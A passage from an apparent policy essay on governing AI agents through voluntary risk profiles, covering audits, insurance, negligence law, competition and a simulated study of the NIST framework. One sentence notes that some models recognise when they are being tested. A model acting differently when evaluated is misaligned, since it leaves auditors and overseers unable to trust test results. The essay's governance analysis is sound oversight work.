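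A framework can name a risk that an auditor has no way to test for. The Eticas validation covered privacy and bias, not agents. Madkour and colleagues concede three problems with their own Berkeley profile that would make an agent audit difficult: immature measurement, inconsistent terms and high cost. If inconsistent terms lead one auditor to rate an agent L3 and another to rate it L4, only the second will ask for the emergency shutdown that the profile recommends. The cost is high partly because few people can do the work. PPC Land reports that evaluators need substantial expertise and access to information that the developer may hold. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

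### Evidence of adoption and effect

There appears to be no public evidence that any organisation running agents has adopted either profile, or that adopting one has reduced harm. Both profiles are less than a year old and companies don't have to report using them, so some may have adopted one without announcing it. But for now, a company deciding whether to spend money on a profile can judge it only by the arguments for the profile's individual controls.

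The closest thing to a test is of the AI RMF itself, and it used simulated employees. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the framework and had it respond, in one of four employee roles, to problems at a lender. Half the responses were about a conventional model that scores loan applications, and half about a language model that assists the staff who assess them. Another model scored the 120 responses.

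All 120 turned the framework into sensible activity for the role. Only 57 led to what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, such as a clearer decision or a correction, and 22 included a plausible way to reduce risk (17 for the scoring model and 5 for the assistant).

All 30 responses from senior executives produced governance value, compared with 3 of 30 from the people who ran the system. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority, since the people closest to the system can see a problem but often can't stop it or pay to fix it. The study's scoring partly produced this result, because a response had to connect to someone with authority to get full marks. The result still supports giving the person named in an agent's register the power to suspend the agent.

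The study can't show how real companies behave, and it didn't include an agent that acts by itself. An agent might do better than the lending assistant, because software can inspect and block its tool calls, while nobody can stop a persuasive summary from influencing a loan officer. It might also do worse, because it acts before anyone has read its output.

A company can test whether a profile reduces common errors. Suppose the manufacturer thinks its new controls would cut wrong payments from 10 to 5 per thousand invoices. It could assign invoices at random to the old or new controls. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 4,700 invoices in each group, which would take a little over nine months. To detect the halving of a fraud that affects one invoice in 10,000, it would need about 470,000 in each group, which would take 78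 years. Companies would have to pool their records to study losses that rare.

### Describing risks or controlling them

Stanford Law School's commentary calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but says it "describes the fire without providing the extinguisher". Its author prefers specific controls and offers a catalogue of 48.

One reply is that a profile is supposed to set outcomes and let its users choose the mechanism. NIST, NSA and CISA say they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of how their October practices are implemented.

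The reply doesn't justify vague outcomes, because an outcome can be specific without mentioning technology. For example, an auditor can check that "No vendor receives more than €5,000 in 30 days without approval from someone who didn't request the purchase." The charge is also too broad, because the Berkeley profile contains specific advice, such as encrypting logs and shutting down an agent that reaches data outside its scope. The commentary gives no measurements to show that its 48 controls work better. Both documents would be more useful if each recommendation came with a test.

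### How voluntary guidance gains force

A company may have to follow a voluntary profile because a customer, an insurer or a court expects it to. Contracts are the most direct way to make a profile binding. If the manufacturer's purchase contract includes a profile's recommendation, the vendor has to follow it, whatever the profile's status. The contract should quote the wording, describe the test and name the version, since the Alliance's document is a draft and its numbering may change. Government purchasing can have the same effect across an industry, and Wallsten and Oh Lam expect it to.

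Insurers can make cover conditional on meeting a standard, or charge more to businesses that don't meet it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that certification lets an insurer assess an applicant faster, and that a lapsed or false certificate can give it grounds to dispute a claim. This pressure is weak for now. The paper reports that most of the risk from agents falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

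The AI RMF is also hard for insurers to use, because it has no certification or pass marks. Trout and colleagues compare it with AIUC-1, a private standard that requires agents to reach set scores in tests and is updated every quarter. Their report discloses that the lead author works for the company that maintains AIUC-1. Certifiable tests would suit insurers whoever wrote them, but the lead author's interest in AIUC-1 is a reason to want evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses.

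Electrical safety shows what this route can achieve. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electricity, and building codes later required products certified to its standards. One such standard, from 1996, covers circuit breakers that detect dangerous sparking. US home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Newer wiring and appliances may explain some of the fall, but fire counts at least provide a way to measure outcomes.

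In negligence cases, the question is usually whether a company took reasonable care. Trout and colleagues expect US courts to look to the AI RMF, much as courts already prefer NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to the equivalent ISO standard. They think this is because courts and plaintiffs like free, public documents, especially from a government body. By that reasoning, the two agent profiles would carry less weight than a NIST document. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also gives weight to NIST standards, suggesting that developers charged with recklessness could cite a future NIST standard for agents in their defence.

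Following a standard would rarely decide a negligence case. Trout and colleagues expect courts to keep weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, under the Hand formula. If a precaution costs B and lowers the chance of a loss L by ΔP, leaving it out looks negligent when B < ΔP × L. Suppose email templates with no field for prices cost the manufacturer $2,000 a year and cut the annual chance of leaking suppliers' prices from 5% to 0.5%. If a leak would cost the suppliers $100,000, the templates prevent $4,500 of expected harm a year, which is more than they cost. A court could find the manufacturer negligent for not using them even if no profile mentioned templates.

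Audit paperwork can help a company show that it took care, but it could also hurt the company if it shows that managers knew about a failed test and let the agent keep running.

A legislature can go further and write a framework into law. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A company that had used the framework to fix its payment controls would still have benefited from those fixes, but one that had adopted it only for the legal protection would have had to reconsider whether to keep using it.

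### Effects on competition

Once buyers, insurers and courts rely on a standard, its costs affect who can compete. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that compliance costs burden small firms more. A $50,000 audit takes 5% of annual revenue for a vendor that earns $1 million, but only 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion.

A common standard can also save small vendors money. If 40 customers each send a different security questionnaire every year, and each takes ten hours to complete, the vendor spends 400 hours a year on them. One audit report that every customer accepts could replace most of that work. Whether small firms gain or lose therefore depends on the price of the audit and on whether customers stop sending their own questionnaires.

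The wording of the standard also affects how much work compliance takes. Wallsten and Oh Lam extend their worry about agent identity to any required enforcement layer. If a profile required something like AAGATE, with its gateway, monitoring agents and supporting infrastructure, a ten-person vendor might need to hire engineers just to run the controls. The approval rule needs much less, because many finance packages can already hold a payment until a second person approves it. An auditor can test that feature in an afternoon with a few split orders.
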